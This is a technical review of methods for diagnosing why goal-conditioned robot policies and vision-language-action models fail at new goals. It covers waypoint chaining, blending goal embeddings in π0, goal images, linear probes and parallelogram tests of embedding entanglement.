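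Errors in long-range values would produce the same pattern, and the rule for choosing actions can too, even when nothing is wrong with the encoding. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves this about the rule for planners that predict the results of a few actions and choose the ones that end closest to the goal. In the paper's example, an agent moves along the parabola y = x² toward the goal (2, 4). It starts on the left arm, between x = −1.5 and x = −1, and has to pass through the bottom of the curve. From x = −1, the squared distance to the goal is 18, but at the bottom it is 20. The planner looks only five actions ahead, and every move it considers takes it farther from the goal, so it never moves, even though its predictions are exact and its search is perfect. When given a series of six nearby waypoints, it reaches the goal.

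The same work tested frozen world models (networks that predict the results of actions) on four simulated tasks. Aiming at nearby recorded states, or waypoints, instead of the final goal raised average success from 9.2% to 59.8%. On a block-pushing task, all 89 successes with waypoints included a detour away from the goal, while 100 of the 125 failures without waypoints ended with the agent stalled.

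In one experiment in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) removed learned encodings. They gave a planner the real simulator, so its predictions were perfect, and scored each plan by the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from their targets. The planner, which planned five steps ahead, succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away but only 41% when it was twenty steps away. With a learned model and a distant goal, subgoals from an expert raised success from 30% to 76%.

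These systems search over actions at every step, unlike a goal-conditioned policy, so we can't use the results to estimate how often the same thing happens in policies. But the results show that waypoints can fix failures even in an agent whose goal encoding is perfect.

### Why a chain can fail

A failed chain is harder to interpret. The policy may lack a skill that one of the hops requires, or the planner may have chosen a waypoint that doesn't help the agent reach the goal. The waypoint may be sensible but badly encoded. Or the agent may reach a waypoint in a state from which it can't get to the next one.

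The best evidence for a missing skill is GCIQL's failure in the giant humanoid maze, where its success rate was only 0.2% even with search. HIQL reached 78.1% with the same dataset, so the data contained enough to learn from. The planned path also looked good, with a largest hop ratio of 0.11. Opryshko and colleagues found that GCIQL's humanoid policy is unreliable even when the goal is nearby, so no arrangement of waypoints could help it much. This doesn't fully establish a skill gap, though, because a policy also fails at short hops if its encoder misrepresents nearby goals.

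Poor waypoints can make a competent policy fail. In the giant ant maze, HIQL succeeded 78.6% of the time when long links were penalized but kept in the graph. When Opryshko and colleagues deleted those links instead, success fell to 2.2%, because in 99% of episodes the graph no longer contained a path to the goal. Spacing the waypoints too far apart, with τ = 48 and T = 96, reduced success to 1.1%. The policy was the same each time, so a tester who had tried only one of the bad settings might have wrongly concluded that HIQL couldn't cross the maze.

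Waypoints can lower an agent's success rate. In the medium ant maze, QRL reached the goals 62% of the time on its own and 40% of the time when search gave it waypoints, so its failures with waypoints don't show that it lacks the skills.

A waypoint may also be unlike any goal the policy saw in training. *Topological Necessities* (2026) proves a bound on a low-level policy's error that increases with the difference between the subgoals it receives and those it trained on. One way to check for this problem is to replace the planner's waypoints with ideal ones. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) makes this kind of comparison between a model's predicted subgoals and an oracle's. If the agent succeeds with the oracle's subgoals but fails with the planner's, the planner is the source of the failure.

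It is easiest to test whether a waypoint is badly encoded when many states count as the same place. If the OGBench ant fails to reach one recorded state, the tester can substitute others from the same spot with the legs posed differently. If the ant reaches some of them, the first state's embedding probably caused the failure.

### Failures at the handover

Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026), in *A tale of two goals*, gave agents feasible waypoints from an expert planner, so bad waypoints couldn't explain their failures. Each waypoint specified only a position. They trained separate agents to receive different combinations of goals, with these success rates, in percent:

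| Task | Final goal only | Next waypoint only | Next waypoint and final goal | Next two waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a hallway | 86 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Ball in a winding maze | 2 | 98 | 94 | 100 |
| Cart balancing a pole | 93 | 99 | 78 | 99 |
| Walking humanoid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46 |

The car did much worse with waypoints than with the final goal alone. It moves at a constant speed and gets stuck if it hits a wall. An agent that knows only the next waypoint can arrive there facing the wrong way, with no room to turn toward the one after it. The humanoid had a similar problem, sometimes reaching a waypoint with a step so wide that it then lost its balance and failed to reach the next one.

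Giving the agent the next two waypoints solved most of this problem, because it could prepare for the second while approaching the first. Giving it the next waypoint and the final goal was generally less effective, even though the final goal in principle determines the whole route. Serris and colleagues found signs that the learned values reflected rewards from only the first few waypoints, so the final goal added little useful information. The final goal also varied much more than a second waypoint would, which made the policy harder to learn. These agents were trained with two goals, so this remedy can't be applied to a frozen policy that takes only one.

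VLAs can ignore a switch from one goal to the next. The switching failures that Chen and colleagues found on LIBERO-Goal also occurred on a real robot in a kitchen-style scene. After fine-tuning, π0.5 succeeded in 90% of single tasks but only 33% of switches. It sometimes got stuck and sometimes carried on with the old task, such as putting a bowl on the shelf after the instruction had changed to the sink.

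Chen and colleagues link this to the training data. Each demonstration has one instruction throughout, and the trajectories for different tasks share few states. Once the arm is partway through a task, the state alone is usually enough to predict the next action, so training does little to make the network use the instruction.

They measure the instruction's influence at a state s by

I(A; L | S = s) = H(A | S = s) − H(A | S = s, L),

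where A is the action, L is the instruction and H is entropy, a measure of how varied the actions are. The result is zero if the policy acts the same way under every instruction. Across several models and training methods, this measure had a correlation of 0.74 with success after a switch.

The measure can help explain a failed handover. If it is close to zero, the new instruction barely affects the robot's behavior, which counts as a skill gap from that state. If it is high and the robot still fails, the instruction changes the robot's behavior but doesn't produce a movement that works from that state.

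To repair the problem, Chen and colleagues generated movements that lead from the middle of one task into another, and trained policies on them. On the real robot, the success rate after a switch rose from 33% to 73%. This training taught the policy both to respond to the new instruction and to make the connecting movement, so we can't tell from the improvement which was missing. In simulation, a version that supplied only the opening actions of each connecting movement helped less, which suggests that the policies lacked some of the movement too.

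### Controls for a chaining test

The first control is a limit on how often the goal may change, so that the experimenter can't steer the agent step by step. Test-Time Graph Search usually places waypoints dozens of steps away, so an ant agent has to coordinate its own legs, although the planner still supplies the route. Reporting success for one, two, five and ten changes of goal would be more informative, because an agent that needs one waypoint to cross a maze is much closer to having the whole skill than one that needs thirty. A limit matters even more if an algorithm learns the sequence of goal inputs, since it can tailor every change to one particular trip.

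Replanning more often can lower the agent's success rate. Opryshko and colleagues tried recomputing the path whenever the agent strayed too far from its current waypoint. In the giant humanoid maze, this reduced HIQL's success from 78% to 33%, apparently because the agent kept changing direction.

A second control replaces the planned waypoints with random ones, keeping their number and spacing the same. Some agents fail because they get stuck in a loop, like those in Dash's grid world, and any change of goal might free them. If random waypoints help as much as planned ones, the improvement comes more from changing the goal than from the planned route.

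The tester can also try each hop between subgoals separately, as *Dream What I Can* (2026) does on LIBERO's longer tasks. It resets the simulator to each subgoal in a correct sequence, hands control to the robot, and counts the hop as a success if the relevant objects end up within 5 centimeters of their positions in the next subgoal. A hop that fails from a correct starting state points to a missing skill, a bad subgoal or a badly encoded subgoal.

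Even if every hop works when tested separately, small failure rates can add up. A chain of ten hops that each succeed 95% of the time should succeed about 60% of the time. If it succeeds only 20% of the time, the handovers between hops are the likely cause. To confirm this, the tester can save the states in which the agent arrives at each waypoint and start the next hop from those. If a hop works from the recorded waypoint state but not from the agent's arrival state, the failure is at the handover.

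## Replacing and editing the goal embedding

The chaining test changes the goal during an attempt, but every subgoal still passes through the agent's goal encoder. A swap test bypasses the encoder. The experimenter freezes the policy, starts it from the same state, and replaces either the goal embedding or the hidden states that carry it. If the agent now reaches a goal it had missed, the policy could already produce the behavior from that state.

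The replacement embedding can come from a task the agent already knows, which tests whether such an edit works at all. It can be a blend of the embeddings of two known tasks, which might produce a combination that neither contains. It can also encode the same goal in another form, such as a picture of the finished scene instead of a sentence.

### Writing a known task into π0

Li tried the first two kinds of swap on π0, the model that never put the cream cheese on the cabinet. For each LIBERO task, Li ran π0 on 20 demonstrations and recorded the hidden states at the instruction's positions in every transformer layer. Li then averaged these over all the time steps to get the task's "text latent", T, which has one vector per instruction token in each layer. Because T is an average, it doesn't change during an attempt, so the policy still has to track its progress from the camera and the joint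 readings.

Li then replaced the instruction with blank spaces and added T to the hidden states at those positions on every step. These are the success rates, in percent:

| Input to π0 | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 98 | 95 | 97 |
| Blank instruction | 28 | 16 | 23 |
| Blank instruction plus text latent | 94 | 82 | 81 |
| Tokens decoded from the latent's first layer | 92 | 66 | 98 |

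π0 had trained on all these tasks, so the table doesn't reveal any new behavior. It does establish that the hidden states at the instruction's positions can call up a whole task.

For the last row, Li replaced each vector in the latent's first layer with the vocabulary token whose embedding was most similar, and used the resulting text as the prompt. Most of these prompts are gibberish. For a task about a black bowl on a cookie box, a version decoded from the third layer contains the words "black" and "cookie" among meaningless symbols. A prompt evidently doesn't have to be a sensible sentence to work, so a tester who tries only rewordings may miss inputs that succeed.

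### Blending two tasks

To test new combinations, Li built a benchmark of 20 tasks called libero-ood. Each task pairs a pick-up location with a put-down location that π0 learned to reach in separate tasks, and no demonstration connects the two. Six of the tasks recombine objects and destinations in the LIBERO-Goal scene. Another six have the robot carry a bowl from a position in LIBERO-Spatial to the stove or the cabinet. The other eight bring in items from LIBERO-Object.

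Suppose T₁ is the text latent of a task with the right pick-up place, and T₂ that of a task with the right destination. At time step t, Li changes the hidden states h at the instruction's positions to

h + (1 − α)(T₁ − T₂) + α(T₂ − T₁), where α = t/λ, up to a maximum of 1.

This simplifies to h + (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂). At the start, the edit pushes the model toward the first task and away from the second. It shrinks to zero halfway through and then grows in the opposite direction. The constant λ controls how fast this happens, and Li normally set it to the average length of a LIBERO task. For putting the wine bottle in the bowl, Li cut λ to 14 steps because the two objects are close together.

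π0 succeeded in 9% of 200 attempts with ordinary instructions and in 83% with the blended latents. Its successes at putting the cream cheese on the cabinet rose from zero to ten out of ten attempts. Blending only the word embeddings in the bottom layer was less effective, with success rates of 42% and 41% on the two halves of the benchmark.

The new instruction still mattered, since success fell to 25% when Li blanked it out and kept the blended latents. One possible reason is that, according to the formula, the edit is zero halfway through the blend. At that point, a model with a blank instruction has no goal, while a model with the real instruction can still use the new sentence. π0's encoding of that sentence therefore probably contains something useful, even though the sentence rarely works by itself.

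Li also tried a much simpler method, which gives the model the first task's instruction and switches to the second task's instruction at step λ/2. The table compares this with the ordinary instruction on libero-ood, in percent:

| Model | New instruction | Two familiar instructions, switched midway |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 9 | 69 |
| π0-FAST | 15 | 35 |
| UniVLA | 21 | 2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1 | 0 |

For π0, one change of sentence achieves most of what the blended latents do. It needs no access to the network's hidden states.

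### Did π0 already have the capability?

Li concludes that π0 already has a "locked" capability to do these tasks. There is good evidence for this. The weights didn't change, and the latents are averages of π0's own hidden states, unlike prompts optimized for success. π0 also had to produce the path from the pick-up place to the destination, which no demonstration had shown.

If edits of this kind are permitted, π0's best sequence of inputs succeeds at least 83% of the time on these tasks, so the skill gap is at most 17 points, even against a reference agent that never fails. If only instructions are permitted, with one change per attempt, the gap is at most 31 points.

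However, Li chose which two tasks to combine, which came first and how quickly to move from one to the other. An agent working alone would have to infer all of this from the new sentence. The sequencing gap and the encoding gap together account for at least 74 points, but blending the latents doesn't show how much each contributes, because it changes both the content and the timing of the goal input. Prompt switching is closer to a pure test of sequencing, since the encoder processes two familiar sentences as usual, and it recovers 60 of the 74 points. A single fixed input might recover just as many, but Li didn't search for one.

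"Locked" therefore describes π0's movements well, but it is less clear that π0 has a locked ability to work out which movements a new sentence requires and when to make them.

π0 failed one libero-ood task in all ten attempts, even with blended latents. It was told to move the bowl beside the plate to the stove, but it kept putting the bowl on the plate. A missing skill is unlikely, because π0 moved the same bowl to the cabinet in eight of ten attempts and moved a bowl from the center of the table to the stove every time. Li suspects that the latent for the first of the two blended tasks was too strong or the latent for the second too weak, which would be a fault in the intervention.

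The other models' failures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The edit can break the policy, so a failed swap doesn't establish that the skill is missing. Prompt switching lowered UniVLA's success rate from 21% to 2%, so it must have disrupted some attempts that would have succeeded. When Li applied blended latents to π0-FAST, the robot tended toward the right behavior, but the model's action decoder often couldn't turn the output into valid movements.

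### Picking up an object or returning to a place

Li's other experiments raise doubts about what skill the blended latents revealed. In LIBERO-Object, the robot has to put a named item in a basket. The item is in the center of the scene in five of the ten tasks and in the top-right corner in the other five. Li used only two instructions for all ten tasks, asking for the cream cheese whenever the target was in the center and for the alphabet soup whenever it was in the corner, so the instruction named the wrong object in eight tasks. The four models still put the target in the basket in 86–99% of attempts.

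Li then moved the targets to places other than the center and the corner. All four models failed every time. The arm went to the target's old position, picked up whatever was there and dropped it in the basket.

Li calls this spatial overfitting. On this account, "cream cheese" means roughly "whatever is where the cream cheese used to be". Some libero-ood tasks depend on this overfitting. In one, a carton of orange juice stands in the wine bottle's usual place, and the bottle stands where the cream cheese used to be. Li got π0 to pick up the juice by giving it the latent and word embeddings for the wine bottle, even though the real bottle was within reach. π0 succeeded in 85% of attempts on the four tasks with this kind of substitution.

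The two-instruction test doesn't establish that the name is what selects the place, because the scene could do so as well. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran a complementary test. They kept each LIBERO-Object scene fixed and named a different object that was visible and within reach. These are the results for four frozen models, in percent:

| Model | Went for the named object | Went for the original target |
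|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| FastWAM | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 |

If the object's name determined where the models went, many more of these attempts should have gone elsewhere. Each scene contains the original target and five of the suite's other nine objects. Only four of those nine share the target's trained position, so at least one of the five replacement names belongs to an object trained at the other position. If the researchers used the names equally often, at least a fifth of attempts should have gone there. In three of the models, fewer than 4% went anywhere but the original target. The scene therefore seems to determine the destination in this suite, as in the vision shortcuts that Yu Fang and colleagues found. Li's account fits LIBERO-Goal better, since all its tasks share one scene.

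For the cream cheese task, the blended latents may have shown only that π0 can go to one remembered place, close the gripper, go to another and open it. That is enough to put the cream cheese on the cabinet in the usual layout, so π0 has the skill from those starting states. The result is not evidence that π0 can find cream cheese elsewhere on the table. If the object has moved to another place that π0 learned to reach in training, an experimenter who sees the layout first can choose the latent for that place, as Li did with the orange juice. This does not work for places π0 never learned to reach.

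Training on more object positions can help. *SkillWeaver* (2026), which generates new robot demonstrations automatically, includes a test of π0.5 on LIBERO-Object tasks with the objects moved. After training on the original demonstrations, π0.5 never succeeded with the moved soup, cream cheese or ketchup. After training that included generated demonstrations, it succeeded in 100% of attempts with the soup and 98% with the cream cheese, but only 6% with the ketchup. The generated demonstrations may have taught the model new reaching movements, or they may have taught it to look for the object.

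The intervention itself can also tie the robot to a place. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* recorded π0.5's activity during one task and wrote it into the model during another, in the last two of the 18 layers that generate actions. In simulation, the robot's actions resembled those of the recorded task 99.6% of the time. On a real arm, with the object moved 10–15 centimeters from its recorded position, writing in the recorded activity sent the arm to the old position in all 50 trials. Without it, the same policy went to the object's new position.

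Hidden states this close to the output nearly specify the movement, so the experiment is more like replaying a recording than replacing a goal. Li's text latents come from earlier in the computation, but they may also carry some location information, because the hidden states at the instruction's positions take in information from the camera. Li's tests with two instructions and with moved targets avoid this problem because they used ordinary prompts and no edits.

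### Controls for a swap

A large edit might change a robot's behavior simply by disrupting the network. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* contains a set of controls for this. The researchers replaced the instruction with filler words of the same length, so the model no longer knew which task to do. Separately, they measured how the true instruction changed the hidden states compared with the filler. They then added that difference back in one layer of the part that processes images and language. The table gives success rates on the intended task, in percent:

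| Input | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 93 | 92 | 96 | 91 | 100 |
| Filler only | 8 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| Filler plus the task's own edit | 75 | 52 | 56 | 93 | 27 |
| Filler plus a random vector of equal size | 4 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Filler plus another task's edit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The random vector tests whether any disturbance of the same size would have worked. It made little difference in the first four models, so the direction of the edit must matter. The other task's edit is a stricter control because it resembles something the network normally produces. If an unrelated task's edit had helped just as much, the benefit might have come from making the input look like a real instruction, regardless of which task it specified. Recording what the robot does under the unrelated edit would also be useful, since a robot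 that switches to the unrelated task is clearly using its goal input.

The task's own edit is the positive control. The models had learned every task in the table, so a sound edit should restore performance on them. The edit barely did so in OpenVLA-OFT, so if it also failed on an unseen goal in that model, we would learn nothing about the model's skills.

The choice of layer also matters. For π0.5, edits in layers 2 and 5 worked, after a pilot in layers 9 and 13 found nothing. X-VLA spreads the instruction's information into the image positions, so those had to be edited too. The best form of edit also differs between models. Adding one direction at every position was enough in π0.5 but failed in all 150 attempts in SmolVLA, where each position needed its own vector. A tester who tried only one layer or one form of edit could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the goal information wasn't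 there.

Li used blank and masked prompts as baselines but did not compare the text latents with random vectors or those from unrelated tasks. A random vector is unlikely to have produced 83% success on specific new combinations, given how little random vectors achieved even on familiar tasks. A more informative control for libero-ood would reverse the order of the two latents, or keep the order and change when the switch happens. That would show how much of the success depends on the experimenter's plan.

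### The same goal as a sentence and as an image

Changing the form of the goal avoids some of these problems because the agent was designed to accept the replacement input. If a robot fails when told to put the knife in front of the microwave but succeeds when shown a picture of the knife there, it has the skill, and the problem lies in how it handles the sentence. The test requires a single policy that accepts both forms, because separate policies trained on images and text could also differ in the skills they learned.

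*Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (Myers, He and colleagues, 2023) presents a suitable agent, called GRIF. One encoder turns an instruction into an embedding, and another embeds a pair of images showing the starting scene and the goal. Training pulls the two embeddings together when the instruction and the images describe the same task. A single policy network then acts on either embedding. Only 7,000 of the recorded trajectories had instructions, but the image encoder let the policy learn from another 47,000 without any.

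Myers and colleagues' main results concern instructions and don't compare the two forms on the same tasks. But one of their experiments damages the encoding, and another damages the skills. When they matched instructions to the goal image without the starting image, the robot failed at almost everything, probably because an instruction such as "move the pan to the left" describes a change, which one picture can't show. When they removed the 47,000 trajectories that had no instructions, success also fell sharply, but mainly because the robot handled objects less well, not because it misunderstood the instruction.

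Later work has not filled the gap. *Temporal Representation Alignment* (2025) presents a related method for combining tasks and includes comparisons with an image-only policy and a text-only policy. It describes these as separately trained, so a difference between them could come from their skills. π0.7, a successor to π0, is a more promising candidate. According to *π0.7* (2026), the model was trained with detailed language, information about each episode and images of subgoals, all of which are optional when the robot is in use. An experimenter could therefore give the same frozen model an instruction with or without a subgoal image.

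A failure with the image wouldn't show that the skill is missing. *GIFT* (2026) adds goal images to a VLA during fine-tuning. When one of its experiments used only the images, without language, fine-tuning became unstable and success fell to 0% on both grasping and stacking. The policy had been built around language, and images alone couldn't replace it.

The goal image may also be wrong. No photo of the finished scene exists before the robot acts, so in practice an image generator often has to produce the goal image from the current scene and the instruction. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) warns that an unfaithful image misleads the policy from the first step. A tester can avoid this by having a person arrange the finished scene and then photographing it.

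If the robot succeeds with a goal image but fails with a sentence, the sentence may have been too vague for any encoder. An image usually contains more information. It shows exactly where the knife should end up, while "in front of the microwave" allows a range of positions. Adding the missing detail to the sentence would test whether vagueness caused the failure.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, changed the goal image while keeping a real robot's policy frozen. Their model, HumanWAM-Goal, predicts future camera images along with actions. In training, 80% of its examples had a goal image taken from later in the same recording and the rest had none, so the model can also work from language alone. Starting from the same arrangement of colored blocks, the robot put a bottle where the goal image showed it, either on the table in front of the green block or on top of the large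 purple block. The model had no extra training on this task, and the robot released the bottle somewhat unsteadily on the purple block.

After further training on specific tasks, the same kind of swap changed longer sequences of actions. The robot reversed which bins it used for toy cars and plush toys, or opened the middle drawer instead of the upper one. It also followed images in which human hands rather than robot grippers held the objects in their final positions.

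Ma and colleagues present these as selected examples, without success rates. On a separate set of 20 tasks, versions of the model without task-specific training succeeded in 20–31% of attempts, so one good attempt per image is weak evidence of reliability. The examples are good evidence that the goal image influences the policy, since the starting scene was the same each time. But every goal was given as an image, so the examples don't show whether a written instruction for the same arrangement would have failed.

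## Measuring entanglement with probes

A probe is a small model, often a linear classifier, that researchers train to predict a property of the goal, such as the target object, from the goal embedding. Unlike a swap test, it doesn't replace the embedding. Training the probe doesn't change the agent's weights. The robot may not have to move either, because the encoder can embed instructions that the agent has never carried out.

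If an embedding represents object and destination separately, a probe trained to recognize "on the cabinet" in some instructions should recognize it with any object. If the embedding entangles the two, the probe may fail when the instruction names a new object.

### Why familiar goals are a poor test

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, linear probes identified the current task from hidden states with 97.7–100% accuracy in OpenVLA-OFT and 100% in GR00T N1.5. Entangled and disentangled encodings could both produce these scores. LIBERO-Goal has only ten tasks, and a linear classifier can fit any labeling of ten 512-dimensional vectors if they are affinely independent. A probe can therefore identify ten familiar goals by memorizing an arbitrary vector for each.

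Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, the researcher assigns random labels to the inputs and trains the same kind of probe to predict them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the random labels. If a probe predicts the destination perfectly from ten familiar instructions but also learns random labels perfectly, its selectivity is zero, and its accuracy doesn't show how the embedding is organized.

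Selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) assigned a random part of speech to each distinct word, and a powerful probe still predicted it with 74% accuracy, about 20 points below its score on the real parts of speech. This is probably because an embedding that identifies a word also identifies any label assigned to it. The same would happen if a researcher gave each object in a robot's instructions a random number.

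Testing the probe on held-out combinations avoids much of this trouble. The researcher trains a destination probe on some pairs of object and destination, then tests it on other pairs of the same objects and destinations, so memorizing whole instructions doesn't help the probe. For diagnosis, the most useful test pairs are ones the agent didn't train on either, since those are the goals it fails to reach.

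*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) used a similar split to test behavior. Each object appeared in three of five regions during training and in the other two during testing. SmolVLA's success rate fell from 44% on familiar object-region pairings to zero on new ones, and the model no longer reliably approached the object named in the instruction. Probing the same model on the same split could help show whether the object's name could no longer be decoded from its representations, or was still decodable but no longer guided the arm.

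A VLA's hidden states change throughout an attempt, so it matters when the embeddings are recorded. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* that the representation influences the robot's actions, which change the scene and therefore the next representation. Halfway through an attempt, a probe might infer the destination from the arm's position, so it is safer to record every embedding at the start. The probe also shouldn't be able to identify the target from the scene alone. Jiang and colleagues prevented this by pairing each of ten LIBERO-Object scenes with six different instructions.

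### The interaction share

A probe gives an accuracy, which depends partly on the probe. Entanglement can also be calculated from the embeddings themselves. If z(c, p) is the embedding of an instruction to take object c to destination p, we can write it as

z(c, p) = m + a(c) + b(p) + i(c, p).

Here m is the average embedding over all combinations. The vector a(c) is the difference between the average for object c and m, and b(p) is the same for destination p. The interaction i(c, p) is whatever remains. If every combination counts once, the squared lengths of these parts add up, so we can measure entanglement as the interaction's share of the total variance:

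entanglement = Σ |i(c, p)|² / Σ |z(c, p) − m|².

The share is zero when each object and each destination always contributes the same vector.

Take the toy arm with two cubes and two bins, which trained on every combination except blue-right. The sign of the first input number selects the cube and the sign of the second selects the bin. Suppose the encoder reuses the vector for blue-left when it receives the new instruction. (These numbers, like the others for the toy arm, are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.)

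| Goal | Embedding | m + a + b | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-left | (−1, −1) | (−1, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| Red-right | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Blue-left | (1, −1) | (1, −1.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Blue-right | (1, −1) | (1, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) |

The squared interactions add up to 1 and the total variance to 7, so the interaction share is 1/7, or about 14%. The share is low even though the encoder makes the new goal impossible, because the first number, which selects the cube, varies a lot and has no interaction. In the second number alone, which selects the bin, the share is a third.

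The interaction share should also be compared with a baseline. If every combination of C objects and P destinations has its own arbitrary label, so that the CP instruction vectors are equally long and mutually perpendicular, the interaction share is (C − 1)(P − 1)/(CP − 1). That is 33% for two objects and two destinations but 60% for four of each.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, used nearly the same measure on image encoders such as CLIP, with properties such as shape, color and position in place of object and destination. They first kept only the directions their probes used, and rescaled them so that a few directions wouldn't dominate the measure. The sum of separate parts then explained 40–60% of the variance in trained encoders, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline, so by this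 measure interactions between properties still account for about half of the variance in a good image encoder.

### From measurement to test

When the interaction is zero, changing "red" to "blue" shifts the embedding by the same vector for either bin. The four embeddings form a parallelogram, and three corners predict the fourth:

z(c₂, p₂) ≈ z(c₂, p₁) + z(c₁, p₂) − z(c₁, p₁).

Substituting m + a + b for each embedding on the right leaves m + a(c₂) + b(p₂), because the terms for c₁ and p₁ cancel. If the embeddings also include an interaction term i, the encoder's output differs from the prediction by i(c₂, p₂) − i(c₂, p₁) − i(c₁, p₂) + i(c₁, p₁).

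For the toy arm, the prediction for blue-right is (1, −1) + (−1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (1, 1). The experimenter can now give this vector to the frozen policy, and the arm puts the blue cube in the right bin. This turns a measurement of the encoder into a test of the whole agent. Here are the results for three possible encoders:

| Encoder | Its vector for blue-right | Interaction share | Bin | Parallelogram vector | Bin |
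|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuses blue-left | (1, −1) | 1/7 | Left | (1, 1) | Right |
| Adds a cube vector and a slightly wrong bin vector | (1, −0.1) | 0 | Left | (1, −0.1) | Left |
| Exaggerates blue-right | (1, 5) | 1/7 | Right | (1, 1) | Right |

The first and third encoders have the same interaction share, but only the first fails, because the policy responds only to the signs. The second has no interaction and still fails. Its parallelogram vector equals its own output, so the test can't show that the arm has the skill.

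If the policy succeeds when given a parallelogram vector, that is strong evidence of an encoding gap, provided the permitted inputs include vectors that no real instruction produces. The vector stays the same for the whole attempt, unlike the text latents that Li blended over time, so the success can't come from a well-timed change of goal. The formula also fixes the vector in advance, so success is less likely to be luck than in a search over many candidates. Failure is much weaker evidence against an encoding gap, since the vector may be unlike any the policy encountered in training.

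The test also needs three corners that the agent has learned. LIBERO-Goal provides them for putting the wine bottle on the plate:

(bottle on cabinet) + (bowl on plate) − (bowl on cabinet).

It doesn't provide them for putting the cream cheese on the cabinet. The cream cheese only goes into the bowl, and nothing else goes there, so no trained task links the cream cheese to another destination. The four same-color pairings that Yang and colleagues used for training have the same problem, because no two share a cube or a plate.

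Riveland and Pouget (2024), in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, ran a version of this test. Their recurrent networks learned 50 simple tasks modeled on psychology experiments, such as pointing toward the stronger of two stimuli or, in the "anti" version, the weaker. Some tasks came in two versions, each using a different sensory channel. In one set of networks, every task had its own arbitrary vector, perpendicular to all the others. These networks averaged 39% correct on tasks left out of their training. (That is better than guessing, because all the tasks share some rules.) The researchers then built each new task's vector from related ones:

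(weaker, channel 1) = (weaker, channel 2) − (stronger, channel 2) + (stronger, channel 1).

The average rose to 60%, so the arbitrary vectors caused part of the original failure. Networks given embeddings of written instructions did much better still when the researchers combined those embeddings in the same way. Yang, Joglekar and colleagues had earlier found in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* that networks trained on 20 tasks could perform some of them when given a combination of other tasks' instructions.

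### Information that the policy doesn't use

A probe can find information that has no effect on behavior. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties such as part of speech from the representations of the language model BERT and measured how much worse its word predictions got. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with the property's importance to the predictions.

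For a robot, the equivalent is to remove the directions that a probe uses and run the policy again. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* did this with probes that predicted the robot's movements almost perfectly, and the robot then failed. One could do the same with probes for the target object or the destination, removing random directions as a control.

Changing the instruction is a simpler check. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* found that renaming the object in π0.5's prompt hardly changed where the arm ended up, even though probes could classify the prompts almost perfectly. The name accounted for 5.7% of the variance in the hand's final position over 220 LIBERO-Object attempts and 1.6% over 180 LIBERO-Goal attempts, and neither effect was statistically significant. However, the final position doesn't reliably show which object the arm went for. Every LIBERO-Object task ends at the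 basket, so the arm would finish in the same place whichever object it fetched.

Even a perfect score from a target probe wouldn't show that the object's name controls the arm. Jiang and colleagues have better evidence of whether it does, because they recorded which object the robot went for, and π0.5 rarely chose the newly named one.

Sometimes the policy has no access to the layer under study. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026) compares CRL with a new variant. In CRL, the policy receives the raw goal g, and only the value function uses the goal embedding ψ(g). In the variant, the policy instead receives the direction and distance from the current state's embedding ψ(s) to ψ(g).

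Swaminathan and colleagues mapped the distance between ψ(g) and the embedding of each position in a maze. In one training run where CRL failed, the area that appeared close to the goal spread into parts of the maze that the agent never reached from its start. They caution against blaming the failure on this map, because CRL's policy never receives ψ. The embedding may have influenced the policy during training, through the value function. After training, replacing ψ(g) could change every action in their variant, but it can't change what CRL's policy does, so a parallelogram test on CRL would be pointless.

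### Do separate encodings help with new goals?

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that changed how an agent's goal embeddings were organized. Oh, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a Minecraft-based world to visit, pick up or transform seven types of object, using only some of the possible combinations. For some agents, an extra training objective pushed the embeddings to form parallelograms, so that the difference between "visit" and "pick up" would be the same for every object. Further terms kept the embeddings of different tasks apart, to prevent the agent from giving every task the same embedding.

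| What was new | Success on trained tasks | Success on new tasks, ordinary training | Success on new tasks, extra objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination of action and object | 99.8% | 34.8% | 99.5% |
| Number of repetitions | 97.5% | 24.9% | 94.5% |
| Object whose type determines the action | 99.7–99.8% | 2.2% | 99.7% |

In the first row, the two agents were equally good at the tasks they had practiced, so their performance on those tasks would not have revealed the difference. The extra objective gave the agent no practice at the new combinations, so the improvement must have come from how the embeddings were organized. (In the last row, the objective also provided information about which objects belonged together, which the agent couldn't have worked out alone.) But the policies were trained alongside the embeddings, so the experiment doesn't show that the original policy would have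 succeeded with better vectors.

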